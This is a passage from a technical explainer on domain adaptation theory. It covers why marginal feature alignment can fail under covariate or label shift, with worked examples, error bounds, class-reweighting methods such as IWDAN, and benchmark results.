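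More recent work acknowledges the problem but doesn't remove it. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns that marginal alignment cannot produce a low target error when every shared classifier performs poorly. *Geometric Moment Alignment for Domain Adaptation via Siegel Embeddings* (2025) justifies a new alignment method with a bound of this type, but covers only shifts for which the remaining term is zero and concedes that minimising the divergence is otherwise insufficient.

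### A version of the bound that seems to support the rule

A related bound looks more favourable to matching P(X) when X causes Y. In *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019) replace the joint error with the average difference between the two domains' labelling functions, which give the probability of label 1 for each input. Under covariate shift these functions are identical, so this term is zero. The bound then contains only the source error and a divergence between the marginals, and Zhao and colleagues comment that matching the marginals and keeping the source error small is sufficient in this case.

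Together with the independence principle, this looks like a proof that we should match P(X) when X causes Y.

Alignment shrinks the divergence between source and target features, so we have to apply the bound to φ(X). The labelling functions are then P(Y|φ(X)), which can differ between domains even when P(Y|X) is stable, as in the earlier example with X1 OR X2. *Joint Contrastive-Adversarial Representation Learning for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2026) includes a proof that if P(φ) and P(Y|φ) are both the same in source and target, every classifier on φ has the same error in both, but marginal alignment aims to match only P(φ).

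### A perfect match that reverses the labels

Zhao and colleagues give an example in which the missing condition fails as badly as it can. The input is a single number.

- In the source, inputs are uniform on [−1, 0], and the label is 1 above −1/2.
- In the target, inputs are uniform on [1, 2], and the label is 1 below 3/2.

The rule "predict 1 between −1/2 and 3/2" is correct for every input in both domains, so the two domains share the same P(Y|X). This is covariate shift. Before any alignment, the joint error is zero if the class of classifiers includes intervals.

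Now let φ move each domain onto [0, 1], by adding 1 to the source inputs and subtracting 1 from the target inputs. Both sets of features are uniform on [0, 1], so every measure of divergence is zero. But in the source the label is 1 when φ is above 1/2, and in the target it is 1 when φ is below 1/2. Whatever a classifier predicts at a given point of [0, 1], it is right in one domain and wrong in the other. So for every classifier h on these features,

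$$\varepsilon_S(h) + \varepsilon_T(h) = 1$$

The classifier that is perfect in the source is wrong about every target input. The bound still holds because the joint error has risen from 0 to 1, but it no longer limits the target error.

A different φ would have worked, one that still adds 1 to the source inputs but maps each target input x to 2 − x, flipping the target interval as well as shifting it. The features are then uniform on [0, 1] in both domains, and in both the label is 1 for features above 1/2. This φ and the harmful one both have zero source error and zero marginal penalty, so the training objective is the same for both, and more unlabelled target data would not help. Comparing class proportions would not reveal the mistake either, since they are one half in both domains.

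*Prominent Roles of Conditionally Invariant Components in Domain Adaptation* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes this failure in terms of label-flipping features. A feature is label-flipping if, for some class, its correlation with membership of that class is positive in one domain and negative in the other. The harmful φ is label-flipping because its correlation with the label is 0.87 in the source and −0.87 in the target. The symptom in clinics A and D is also label-flipping, with correlations of 0.6 and −0.6.

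Wu, Chen and colleagues said there was no practical way to check whether marginal alignment had found truly invariant features. Their remedy uses features whose distribution within each class stays the same. *From Approximation to Emergence* mentions a different response, testable learning, in which the learner may refuse to predict on a target sample if it can't guarantee low error.

### Overlap between source and target

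In the interval example, no source input occurs in the target. Johansson and colleagues give an example with the same property, in which the features are a choice between two measurements.

Each input is a point in a square, with coordinates x1 and x2 between −1 and 1, and the label is 1 when x2 is positive. The source covers the upper-left and lower-right quarters of the square, and the target covers the other two. Each coordinate alone is uniform in both domains, so choosing either one as φ makes the marginal penalty zero. Either choice also allows zero source error, because in the source x2 is positive exactly when x1 is negative. But in the target, a classifier that predicts 1 when x2 is positive is always right, while one that predicts 1 when x1 is negative is always wrong.

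In this problem, x2 is an ideal invariant representation, but its existence isn't enough because we can't tell from the source labels and target inputs which coordinate it is.

If the source covers every kind of input that occurs in the target, and P(Y|X) is the same in both, labelled source data determine the right prediction for every target input, even when the input distributions differ. Johansson and colleagues criticise marginal penalties for not accounting for this. They compare a problem in which the source covers the whole target with one in which it covers only part of it. The maximum mean discrepancy is larger in the first problem, although only that problem can be solved from the data without further assumptions.

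### Invertible features keep P(Y|X) but can't create overlap

One way to keep P(Y|φ(X)) stable is to make φ invertible, so that no two inputs have the same features. (Merging inputs is harmless if they have the same P(Y|X), but that is hard to check in regions with no labels.)

An invertible φ, however, can't make two domains overlap if their inputs don't. To align them, φ has to map some source inputs and some target inputs to the same features. The harmful φ in the interval example maps the source input −0.25, whose label is 1, and the target input 1.75, whose label is 0, to the same point, 0.75. The useful φ pairs −0.25 with the target input 1.25, whose label is also 1. The classifier's accuracy on the target domain depends on which inputs φ pairs, and the marginal penalty does not constrain that choice.

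Johansson and colleagues derive a bound that separates these effects:

$$\varepsilon_T \le E_S\big[w(\varphi)\,\text{loss}\big] + M\,d_{\text{supp}} + \eta$$

The weight w(φ) is the ratio of target to source density wherever the source density is above a chosen threshold, and 1 elsewhere. The term d_supp measures how much of the target falls where the source has too little data, and M is the largest possible loss. The learner can estimate both of these terms. The last term, η, is the extra target loss caused by information that φ discards, and the learner can't observe it. η is zero if φ is invertible, or if the discarded information matters equally in both domains.

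For φ = age, d_supp is zero because the source clinic has patients of both ages, and η is zero because φ discards nothing. Older patients get a weight of 0.6/0.2 = 3 and younger ones get 0.4/0.8 = 0.5, so the bound is 0.2 × 3 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.22. This equals the target error, whereas the earlier bound was 0.90.

An experiment with handwritten digits supports the criticism. Johansson and colleagues used MNIST as the source and progressively removed digits from the target. The source still fully covered the target, so ordinary training should do well, but DANN's target error rose steadily as they removed digits. When they kept DANN's features and retrained only the classifier on target labels, the error fell almost to that of a model trained entirely on target labels. So the features still contained the information needed to recognise the digits, but the classifier learned from the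 source could not use it properly in the target.

Matching can also succeed when the domains don't overlap. MNIST-M consists of MNIST digits over colour photographs, so essentially none of its images could occur in MNIST. Johansson and colleagues cite earlier results in which training on MNIST alone gave above 55% accuracy on MNIST-M, adding unlabelled MNIST-M images raised this above 80%, and using MNIST-M labels gave over 95%. The networks mostly matched MNIST-M images to MNIST images of the same digit. The general theory doesn't explain why, because it makes no assumptions about how the domains differ.

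### Three linear problems

Chen and Bühlmann (2020), in *Domain adaptation under structural causal models*, make assumptions that let them calculate when matching helps. They study regression, where Y is a number and the risk is the mean squared error. They assume that all relationships are linear, the sample is unlimited, and the domains differ only in constants that shift the averages of some variables.

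Their version of marginal alignment uses a weighted sum of the inputs as the feature, φ(X) = β1X1 + β2X2 + …, and adds a constant to get the prediction. It chooses the weights with the lowest source risk among those that give φ the same mean in source and target. In the three examples, the noise has variance 0.1 in each input and 0.2 in Y.

In the first example, X causes Y:

$$X_i = \pm 1 + \text{noise}, \qquad Y = X_1 + X_2 + \text{noise}$$

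Each of the three inputs has mean 1 in the source and −1 in the target, and X3 has no effect on Y. Ordinary regression on the source finds the correct weights (1, 1, 0). Its risk is 0.200 in both domains, which is the noise in Y, so no predictor can do better.

With matching, the mean of φ is β1 + β2 + β3 in the source and −(β1 + β2 + β3) in the target. These are equal only if the weights sum to zero. The source risk for any weights, with the best constant, is

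$$0.2 + 0.1\big[(1-\beta_1)^2 + (1-\beta_2)^2 + \beta_3^2\big]$$

We therefore want the weights closest to (1, 1, 0) that sum to zero. Subtracting 2/3 from each gives (1/3, 1/3, −2/3), which raises the source risk to 0.333. The mean of φ is then zero in both domains. Since Y averages 2 in the source, the added constant is 2, and the average prediction in the target is also 2. But Y averages −2 in the target because its causes have moved. The predictions there are 4 too high on average, so the target risk is 0.333 + 4² = 16.333.

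The matching constraint required the average prediction to stay the same even though the average of Y had changed. When X causes Y, a shift in P(X) often changes P(Y), and then the distribution of the features that predict Y has to change too.

The second example is anticausal. The mean of Y is zero in both domains, and the inputs are

$$X_1 = Y \pm 1 + \text{noise}, \quad X_2 = Y \pm 1 + \text{noise}, \quad X_3 = \pm 1 + \text{noise}$$

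with plus signs in the source and minus signs in the target. Ordinary source regression gives X1 and X2 a weight of 0.4 each and adds a constant of −0.8 to cancel their shift. In the target the inputs have shifted the other way, so the constant makes the error worse. The average prediction is −1.6 when it should be 0, and the risk is 0.04 + 1.6² = 2.600.

Matching again requires the weights to sum to zero, and the best choice is now (2/7, 2/7, −4/7). The input X3 contains no information about Y, but it has the same shift as the other two, so subtracting it removes the shift from φ. The risk is 0.086 in both domains, above the best possible 0.040 because X3 also adds noise.

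In the third example, Y still causes the inputs, but its mean moves from 1 in the source to −1 in the target. The two inputs are X1 = Y ± 1 + noise and X2 = −Y ± 1 + noise, with +1 in the source and −1 in the target. The mean of X1 goes from 2 to −2, so matching forces its weight to zero. The mean of X2 is −1 + 1 = 0 in the source and 1 − 1 = 0 in the target, because the change in Y cancels the shift in X2. The matched predictor therefore uses only X2, and its average prediction stays at 1 when the mean of Y has fallen to −1. This error of 2 in the mean adds 2² = 4 to the risk.

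| Causal direction | Change in the target | Source regression | With matching | Best linear predictor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| X causes Y | Means of the inputs, and Y as a result | 0.200 | 16.333 | 0.200 |
| Y causes X | Shifts in the inputs only | 2.600 | 0.086 | 0.040 |
| Y causes X | Shifts in the inputs and in Y | 0.200 | 4.067 | 0.040 |

### Why matching works in the second problem

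Suppose Y causes the inputs, and each input is X_i = b_iY + a_i + noise, where a_i is the shift. The mean of φ is then

$$E[\varphi] = (\beta\cdot b)\,E[Y] + \beta\cdot a$$

Since φ = (β·b)Y + β·a + noise, if E[Y] is the same in both domains, φ can have the same mean in both only if β·a is also the same. The distribution of φ given Y is then the same in both domains, so matching P(φ) also matches P(φ|Y), without any target labels. In the third example, E[Y] changes and a change in β·a can offset it, so equal means no longer imply that P(φ|Y) matches.

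Chen and Bühlmann prove a general result for the second kind of problem. Y must cause X, the mechanism must be linear, the distribution of Y must not change, and the domains may differ only in the means of the inputs' noise. The noise in X must also be uncorrelated with the noise in Y. The formulas are simplest when the inputs' noise terms are uncorrelated with one another and all have the same variance, σ²/ρ, where σ² is the variance of Y. Let s be the length of the shift between the domains and u its direction, as a vector of length 1. The target risks are then

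$$\text{best possible: } \frac{\sigma^2}{1+\rho\|b\|^2} \qquad \text{with matching: } \frac{\sigma^2}{1+\rho\|b\|^2-\rho(u\cdot b)^2}$$

$$\text{source regression: } \frac{\sigma^2}{1+\rho\|b\|^2} + \frac{\rho^2 s^2 (u\cdot b)^2}{(1+\rho\|b\|^2)^2}$$

(Their corollary omits the factor ρ² in the last formula, but it follows from their more general theorem.)

The risk of source regression grows with the square of the shift, while the risk with matching depends only on the shift's direction. So matching has the lower risk only when the shift is large enough. In the second example each mean moves by 2, and source regression would have the lower risk if each moved by less than about 0.27. The added risk from matching comes from the term (u·b)², which measures how closely the shift lines up with the direction in which Y moves the inputs. With many inputs and a shift in a random direction, this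 term becomes negligible.

Under these assumptions, the risk with matching is the same in the source and the target (0.086 in the example). A learner with several source domains can therefore match each one to the target separately and keep the predictor with the lowest source risk. This no longer works if the mean of Y changes, because the target risk then includes an extra term equal to the square of that change, however well the means of φ match.

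The penalty also has to measure the property that shifts. If the domains' inputs differ in variance but not in mean, a penalty on means has no effect, and the method reduces to regression on the source data.

A more flexible φ can undo the benefit even when all the assumptions about the data hold. Chen and Bühlmann repeat the second example with the absolute values of the inputs as features. X1 is mostly positive in the source and mostly negative in the target, so its absolute value tends to rise with Y in the source and fall with Y in the target. The means of these features already match, so the penalty does not rule them out. The source risk is 0.044, almost the best possible, but the target risk is 0.667, compared with 0.200 for always predicting zero. The linear method handled this anticausal problem well, but the new features are label-flipping, and neural networks can represent far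 more such features than a linear model can.

### What this means for the rule

In these examples, matching P(X) fails when X causes Y and succeeds in a problem where Y causes X. That success contradicts the survey by Zhou and colleagues, which says matching P(X) is valid only when X causes Y. Chen and Bühlmann's theorem extends the counterexample to a family of problems.

The causal failure is less general. If only the irrelevant input X3 had moved in the first example, matching would have forced its weight to zero, which is the correct weight. The linear analysis also assumes unlimited source data and the right kind of model, so alignment can't improve on source regression. With a small sample or a poor model, alignment might help by discouraging the use of irrelevant inputs. But that benefit would depend on which inputs move, and we can't infer that from a stable P(Y|X).

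All of these cases depend on whether matching P(φ) also matches P(φ|Y). *Failure Modes of Domain Generalization Algorithms* (Galstyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues, 2021) gives a sufficient condition for classifiers. Suppose class proportions are equal and a single classifier on φ is perfect in every domain, including the target. Then matching P(φ) across all domains also matches P(φ|Y), and any classifier perfect on the training domains is perfect on the target.

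This is because a perfect classifier divides the features into one region per class, and the regions are the same in all domains. If P(φ) is also the same in all domains, so is the distribution within each region. The interval example violates this condition, because no classifier on the shifted features is right in both domains. In the original bound, the condition requires a joint error of zero, which the learner can't check without target labels.

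Equal class proportions matter separately because a classifier using perfectly matched features must make some errors whenever the proportions differ between domains, as *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) emphasises.

### Matched sources and an unseen target

All of this assumes that training can compare the source with the target, which is impossible in domain generalization because the target is unseen. *Joint covariate-alignment and concept-alignment* (2022) extends the Ben-David bound to this setting, but training has no access to the terms that involve the unseen domain, so it usually optimises the bound over the seen domains only.

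Albuquerque, Monteiro and colleagues (2019), in *Generalizing to unseen domains via distribution matching*, derive a bound that makes the extra step explicit. They consider mixtures of the source domains, such as a hospital that draws 30% of its patients from the population of one training hospital and 70% from that of another. The set of all such mixtures is the convex hull of the sources. For an unseen domain U, let π_i be the weights of the mixture closest to it. Then

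$$\varepsilon_U(h) \le \sum_i \pi_i\,\varepsilon_i(h) + \gamma + \epsilon + \text{labelling mismatch}$$

where ϵ is the largest divergence between any two sources, γ is the divergence between U and its closest mixture, and the mismatch compares the labelling function of U with that of the mixture. Matching the sources reduces ϵ. It leads to a guarantee through a lemma: if every pair of sources differs by at most ϵ, so does every pair of mixtures.

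The other two terms are γ, which is zero if the unseen domain is a mixture of the sources, and the mismatch, which is zero if all domains share one labelling function. Under both assumptions, Albuquerque and colleagues get a bound with only the weighted source errors and ϵ.

But alignment isn't needed in that case. If the target is a mixture of the sources and they all share one labelling function, any classifier's target error equals the weighted average of its source errors, whether or not the features match, so a classifier that is accurate in every source is also accurate in the target. Matching could only matter for targets outside the convex hull of the sources, by mapping them to features that the sources also produce, and this can't be checked during training. Albuquerque and colleagues report improvements where their assumptions were unlikely to hold, which is evidence that the method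 can help but not that the bound explains why.

*Constrained Maximum Cross-Domain Likelihood for Domain Generalization* (2022) also assumes that the target lies inside the hull, and describes alignment as shrinking the hull towards a point. A target inside the hull is a mixture of the sources, and its features are the same mixture of the sources' features, so they shrink to the same point and still match. The features of a target outside the hull need not shrink to that point.

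For instance, let Y cause two inputs, X1 = Y + a1 + noise and X2 = Y + a2 + noise, with the same noise variances as before, and let the sources differ only in a1. Matching the sources gives X1 a weight of zero and X2 a weight of 2/3, and the risk is 0.067 in every source. If X2 then shifts by 1.5 in the target, every prediction shifts by 1 and the risk rises to 1.067. Because a2 was the same in every source, the sources contained no evidence that X2 could shift. A guarantee on the target risk would require the target to shift only in directions in which the sources already differ.

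Overlap also matters for accuracy in unseen domains. *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2021) proves that for linear classification, covariate shift and a common labelling function are not enough to guarantee this accuracy. The values that the label-determining features take in the new domain must also have occurred in training. *Why Domain Generalization Fail?* (2025) reviews the conditions under which existing methods have guarantees, such as sufficiently many and diverse training domains, and concludes that these conditions are often impractical when only a few domains are available.

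Galstyan and colleagues measured how well invariance learned on training domains extends to unseen ones, using two datasets with equal class proportions in all domains. The first was a version of MNIST in which each domain assigned its own random colour to each digit. All the methods they tried, including ordinary training, produced features that matched across the training domains. With nearly every method, however, features from unseen domains were still easy to distinguish from those of the training domains, and the error on unseen domains usually exceeded 80%. The exception was a penalty that they describe as making features independent of the domain given the label. At the right strength, it achieved invariance in the unseen domains too, with an error of 9%, the same as in training.

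The second dataset, Camelyon17, contains microscope images of lymph node tissue from five hospitals, and the task is to detect tumours. The features of unseen hospitals did match those of the training hospitals about as well as the training hospitals matched one another, but the degree of matching didn't correlate with accuracy. As training made the features more invariant, they often became worse at separating tumour from healthy tissue in the unseen hospitals. Galstyan and colleagues then froze the features of a network already trained on ordinary photographs and trained only the final classifier by empirical risk minimization. These features differed clearly between hospitals, yet the error at the test hospital was 7.7%, compared with 28.7% when they trained the whole network from scratch. The two networks differ in both pretraining and invariance, so the comparison can't isolate the effect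 of invariance, and Galstyan and colleagues describe the causal link as unclear. It does show that a classifier can work well in a new hospital without matched features.

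## What goes wrong when class proportions differ?

Suppose 50% of source cases and 90% of target cases are positive. A network matches its features perfectly across the two domains and makes no errors in the source, so it classifies half of the source cases as positive. Its predictions depend only on the features, which have the same distribution in both domains, so it also classifies half of the target cases as positive. Since 90% of them are actually positive, at least 40% of all target cases are positives that the network classifies as negative.

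A different classifier on the same features can't avoid the problem. It predicts positive for the same share p of examples in both domains, so its error is at least |p − 0.5| in the source and at least |p − 0.9| in the target. The two errors therefore add up to at least 0.4, and at that minimum, lowering the target error raises the source error. With more than two classes, the two errors add up to at least half the sum of the absolute differences between the two domains' class proportions.

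The count doesn't depend on the causal direction, so the limit also applies when X causes Y, the setting where the common rule recommends matching P(X). In the earlier example with age, X causes Y and P(Y|X) is stable, but the share of patients who are ill rises from 22% in the source to 46% in the target because the target's patients are older. For any classifier on perfectly matched features, the source and target errors then sum to at least 0.24.

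To get zero source error in the first example, the network has to give four ninths of the target's positive cases the features of source negatives. This is possible only if those cases look different from source positives. If P(X|Y) is the same in both domains, as with clinics A and B, features match perfectly only when they carry no information about the label, and the source error is 50%. *Adversarial Unsupervised Domain Adaptation with Conditional and Label Shift* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2021) proves that under label shift, matching P(φ) makes P(Y|φ) differ between the domains. Here the probability of a positive would be 0.5 in the source and 0.9 in the target for every value of φ.

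### The general lower bound

Real networks match features only approximately. Zhao and colleagues prove a lower bound that allows for this when there are two classes, and Tachet des Combes and colleagues extend it to any number of classes in *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift*. For every classifier on φ,

$$\varepsilon_S+\varepsilon_T \ge \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\sqrt{JS(Y)}-\sqrt{JS(\varphi)}\right)^2$$

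provided that JS(Y) is at least as large as JS(φ). Here JS(Y) is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the class proportions of the two domains, and JS(φ) is the same divergence between their feature distributions. To compute it, mix the two distributions equally, take the Kullback–Leibler divergence of each one from the mixture, and average the two results. It is 0 for equal distributions and, with base-2 logarithms, 1 for distributions that don't overlap.

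The proof uses the fact that the square root of this divergence is a distance, so a detour can't be shorter than the direct route. The detour goes from the true class proportions in the source to the predicted ones in the source, then to the predicted ones in the target, and then to the true ones in the target. The first and last steps are at most √ε_S and √ε_T. The middle step is at most √JS(φ), because computing predictions from features can't make the domains easier to tell apart. This gives

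$$\sqrt{JS(Y)} \le \sqrt{\varepsilon_S} + \sqrt{JS(\varphi)} + \sqrt{\varepsilon_T}$$

and the bound follows by algebra.

For class shares of 50% and 90%, JS(Y) is 0.147, so with perfect matching the errors must sum to at least 0.073. This assumes base-2 logarithms, as implied by the maximum divergence of 1 that Zhao and colleagues give. Natural logarithms would lower the bound to 0.051. The count gave 0.40. Some of the difference comes from the final algebra, since with zero source error the inequality above already implies a target error of at least 0.147. The rest comes from using the divergence instead of the plain difference in proportions. With perfect matching, the count always gives at least twice the bound.

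Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their bound isn't necessarily the tightest. In their two-interval example, where perfect matching reversed the labels, the class proportions are equal, so the bound is zero even though the errors sum to 1. The bound is therefore useful for proving that some error is unavoidable, but it is a poor estimate of how much.

The bound extends beyond standard DANN to models with separate feature extractors for source and target. Tachet des Combes and colleagues also apply it to the conditional domain adversarial network (CDAN), whose discriminator receives the features multiplied by the classifier's predicted class probabilities. Despite its name, CDAN conditions on predictions rather than true labels. If its discriminator can't distinguish the domains, the predicted class proportions must be equal in both, and the same count applies.

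Zhao and colleagues trained DANN on pairs of digit datasets (MNIST, USPS and the house numbers in SVHN) whose class proportions differ. Target accuracy rose quickly for fewer than ten iterations and then declined gradually, while source accuracy kept rising. We would expect this from the bound, but Zhao and colleagues did not vary the class proportions here, so some other harm from alignment could have caused the decline.

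### Generalized label shift

The errors in the count come from requiring P(φ) to match. Tachet des Combes and colleagues replace that requirement with one they call generalized label shift:

$$P_S(\varphi\,|\,Y=y) = P_T(\varphi\,|\,Y=y) \quad \text{for every class } y$$

Generalized label shift is conditional alignment in which P(Y) can differ between domains. If the feature map φ returns the input itself, it reduces to ordinary label shift, which is often unrealistic. For example, a set of computer-generated bus images and a set of real bus photographs have no images in common. Generalized label shift only requires the features of buses to have the same distribution in both sets.

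If the input determines the label without noise, the true label is a feature that satisfies generalized label shift, because it takes the same value for every case in a class. It fails the marginal condition whenever the class proportions differ, because its distribution then differs between domains. But a constant φ also satisfies generalized label shift, so satisfying it does not ensure that the features are useful.

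Tachet des Combes and colleagues bound the difference between source and target error for any classifier with k classes:

$$|\varepsilon_S-\varepsilon_T| \le \|P_S(Y)-P_T(Y)\|_1\,\text{BER}_S + 2(k-1)\,\Delta$$

The first factor is the sum of the absolute differences between the domains' class proportions. BER_S is the source error rate in the class where the classifier does worst. BER stands for "balanced error rate", which usually means the average of the class error rates. Δ is the largest difference between the domains in how often the classifier mistakes one given class for another, and it is zero under generalized label shift.

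Unlike the upper bounds in the previous section, this bound has no term for the joint error or for the difference between labelling functions. We can estimate BER_S from source labels, but estimating Δ requires target labels unless we assume generalized label shift.

With that assumption there is a simpler result:

$$\varepsilon_S+\varepsilon_T \le 2\,\text{BER}_S$$

Each domain's error is an average of the class error rates, weighted by the class proportions. The class error rates are the same in both domains, so neither domain's error can exceed the highest class error rate. If every class occurs in the source, a classifier with no source errors also has no target errors.

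Clinics A and B satisfy generalized label shift with φ equal to the symptom. A classifier that calls everyone with the symptom ill misclassifies 20% of the ill and 20% of the healthy at both clinics. Its error rates at the two clinics sum to 0.40, exactly the theorem's limit. It is still not the best classifier for clinic B, where 10% of patients are ill, so calling everyone healthy would be wrong only 10% of the time. The theorem limits the error when class proportions change, but adapting the classifier to the new proportions takes a further step.

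### Estimating the class weights

Without target labels, a learner can't compare P(φ|Y) directly. Tachet des Combes and colleagues instead match the target to a reweighted source. The weight of class y is

$$w_y = \frac{P_T(Y=y)}{P_S(Y=y)}$$

If generalized label shift holds, the source has the same feature distribution as the target once each source example counts w_y times. The weights are unknown, but the classifier's own predictions make it possible to estimate them, by a method that Lipton and colleagues developed for ordinary label shift. The algorithm, IWDAN, is a version of DANN and works as follows:

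1. Start with a weight of 1 for every class.
2. During each pass through the data, record the confusion matrix C, whose entry C_ij is the share of source cases with predicted class i and true class j. Also record μ, the share of target cases that the classifier assigns to each class.
3. At the end of the pass, solve μ = Cw for w, and average the result with the old weights.
4. In the next pass, multiply each source example's contribution to the discriminator's loss by the weight of its class. Return to step 2.

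The equation in step 3 holds because, under generalized label shift, a case in class j receives the prediction i equally often in both domains. Its solution is w = C⁻¹μ if C is invertible. Inverting a matrix estimated from a small sample can produce extreme values, so IWDAN instead uses the weights that make Cw closest to μ, provided that no weight is negative and the resulting class proportions sum to 1.

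For clinics A and B, with "ill" first in each list, the classifier based on the symptom gives

$$C=\begin{pmatrix}0.4&0.1\\0.1&0.4\end{pmatrix},\qquad \mu=\begin{pmatrix}0.26\\0.74\end{pmatrix},\qquad w=C^{-1}\mu=\begin{pmatrix}0.2\\1.8\end{pmatrix}$$

Half of clinic A's patients are ill, so the estimated share of ill patients at clinic B is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10, which is correct. With these weights, the symptom's frequency in the source falls from 0.50 to 0.2 × 0.4 + 1.8 × 0.1 = 0.26, the same as in the target. The marginal penalty on the symptom is therefore zero, and minimizing it no longer requires the network to discard the symptom.

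The estimate can be wrong if the assumption behind it is false. Clinics B and C look the same in unlabelled data, so the method would give both the same weights and estimate that 10% of clinic C's patients are ill, when the true share is 36%.

The procedure is also circular, because the weights are correct only if P(φ|Y) matches, and the weights are supposed to make it match. Tachet des Combes and colleagues prove that once the source error is zero and the reweighted features match, the estimate returns whatever weights the training used, which need not be the true ones. In the opening example, if the network has already matched the unweighted features perfectly, it predicts half positives in both domains, and solving μ = Cw gives a weight of 1 for both classes. The procedure then stays at the solution it was meant to avoid, so it has to find reasonable weights early, before alignment has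 distorted the features.

Even with correct weights, matching the reweighted features may not match P(φ|Y). Tachet des Combes and colleagues prove that P(φ|Y) will also match if a single classifier on φ is perfect in both domains, the same condition Galstyan and colleagues used for equal class proportions. When class proportions are equal, every weight is 1, so the method is ordinary marginal alignment and has the same risk of choosing label-flipping features.

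### Correcting the posterior

The weights can also adjust the classifier's output. If P(φ|Y) is the same in both domains, Bayes' rule gives

$$P_T(y\,|\,\varphi) = \frac{w_y\,P_S(y\,|\,\varphi)}{\sum_j w_j\,P_S(j\,|\,\varphi)}$$

At clinic A, a patient with the symptom is ill with probability 0.8 and healthy with probability 0.2. Multiplying these by the weights 0.2 and 1.8 gives 0.16 and 0.36, so the corrected probability of illness is 0.16/0.52 = 0.31. For a patient without the symptom, the corrected probability is 0.04/1.48 = 0.03. Both match the true probabilities at clinic B. The corrected classifier labels every patient there healthy, which reduces its error from 20% to 10%.

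Under pure label shift, this correction requires no alignment or retraining. At clinic C, though, it would raise the old classifier's error rate from 20% to 36%.

Liu and colleagues combine the correction with alignment, for cases in which P(X|Y) changes as well. Street lamps and pedestrians, for instance, change in different ways between day and night, and motorbikes are more common in Taipei than in Tokyo. Their method alternates between estimating the target's class proportions and aligning the reweighted features, and it corrects the posterior at test time. (The formula in their paper omits the weights from the sum in the denominator, so its probabilities don't generally sum to 1.)

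Another method estimates the target's class proportions from average features instead of a confusion matrix. It finds the mixture of the source's class averages that is closest to the target's overall average. For clinic B, this means solving 0.8p + 0.2(1 − p) = 0.26, which again gives p = 0.10. Early estimates are unreliable, so training starts from equal proportions and blends the estimate with the source's proportions for the first five passes.

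On VisDA, which has computer-generated source images and real target images in 12 classes, Liu and colleagues' method reached a mean accuracy of 81.6%, compared with 57.4% for DANN. Besides the class weights, it differs from DANN in other ways, such as using one network as both classifier and discriminator. Without the shared network, its accuracy was still 80.8%, but they do not report results without the class weights, so we can't tell how much of the gain comes from the weights.

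They also tested targets that lack some of the source's classes. In one test on Office-31, a collection of office objects, the source had 31 classes and the target had only 10 of them. Ordinary training had an average accuracy of 87.1%. The MMD method of Long and colleagues reduced it to 71.3% and DANN reduced it to 86.5%, while the method with estimated proportions raised it to 98.2%.

### What reweighting changes in experiments

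Tachet des Combes and colleagues test the role of class proportions more directly by varying them. They created 100 tasks from MNIST and USPS by keeping random subsets of the classes in either the source or the target. IWDAN was more accurate than DANN on all 100, by an average of 6.6 percentage points, and the gain tended to grow with the divergence between the class proportions. Weighting CDAN in the same way improved it on 94 tasks, by an average of 2.3 points. Using the true weights, which a learner would not have, raised the average gains to 8.1 and 2.8 points.

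They also used standard benchmarks, first in their original form and then after keeping only 30% of the source examples from half of the classes. Office-Home contains everyday objects in four visual styles, such as clip art and photographs. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Benchmark | No adaptation | DANN | IWDAN | IWDAN with true weights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Digits | 77.17 | 93.15 | 94.90 | 95.27 |
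| Digits, subsampled | 75.67 | 83.24 | about 92.5 | 94.46 |
| VisDA | 48.39 | 61.88 | 63.52 | 64.19 |
| VisDA, subsampled | 49.02 | 52.85 | 60.18 | 62.10 |
| Office-Home, subsampled | 51.34 | 51.83 | 57.61 | 60.87 |

On VisDA, subsampling the source hardly affected ordinary training but lowered DANN's accuracy by 9 points. This is good evidence that the drop comes from alignment and not from having fewer training images. Reweighting recovered most of the lost accuracy. On subsampled Office-Home, DANN was barely better than no adaptation.

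These figures are the best test accuracy at any point in training, averaged over five runs. Choosing that point requires target labels, so all the adaptation results are optimistic. Tachet des Combes and colleagues chose this measure to be fair to DANN, whose accuracy falls as training continues. On the subsampled digits, DANN's accuracy fell after a few passes through the data, as the network merged over-represented and under-represented target classes. IWDAN kept improving, although its weights never fully converged to the true values.

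To reduce the balanced error rate, IWDAN also reweights the classification loss so that every class counts equally. This matters little for DANN. With true weights on the subsampled digits, reweighting only the classification loss raised accuracy from 83.2% to 84.5%, while reweighting only the discriminator's loss raised it to 94.4%. The main problem was therefore the distribution that DANN was trained to match.

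### Matching the classes as well as the weights

Luo and Ren, in *When Invariant Representation Learning Meets Label Shift* (2024), separate the two requirements. They prove that if class proportions differ, no φ can make the joint distribution P(φ,Y) the same in both domains, since P(Y) is part of it and φ has no effect on P(Y). For a loss of at most M, they bound the difference between the target loss and the reweighted source loss:

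$$|\text{loss}_{S,w}-\text{loss}_T| \le 2M\,\big[\text{error in the class proportions} + \text{mismatch in } P(\varphi|Y)\big]$$

Both terms are total variation distances. The first is zero when the weights are correct, and the second, an average over classes, is zero when each class has the same distribution in the source and target. If both are zero, the reweighted source has the same joint distribution as the target, so the best classifier for one is also the best for the other. Reweighting can fall short even when the reweighted marginals match, because the distributions within classes may still differ.

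Their own algorithm estimates the weights as IWDAN does, but then matches the features class by class with a kernel penalty similar to MMD. It starts with 40 passes of ordinary training on the source to make the network's predictions more reliable, then uses those predictions in place of the missing target labels. On subsampled Office-Home, class-by-class matching alone reached 64.9% accuracy, and adding the weights raised this to 65.9%.

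Luo and Ren also varied how many source examples they kept in half of the classes. The table gives three of their nine settings, with accuracy in percent.

| | 10% kept | 30% kept | 90% kept |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Distance between class proportions | 0.44 | 0.31 | 0.19 |
| Reweighting without alignment | 56.8 | 57.7 | 57.8 |
| Marginal alignment | 55.3 | 56.4 | 58.6 |
| Conditional alignment | 65.4 | 69.3 | 71.4 |
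| Conditional alignment with reweighting | 66.5 | 70.3 | 72.8 |

Marginal alignment was worse than reweighting alone when the class proportions differed most and slightly better when they differed least, as the theory would suggest. Conditional alignment was better than both by at least 8 points in all three settings. Adding weights to it gained only 1.0 to 1.4 points, and the gain was no larger when the proportions differed more. In these experiments, the choice of what to match had a much larger effect than the weights.

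### When the proportions are the answer

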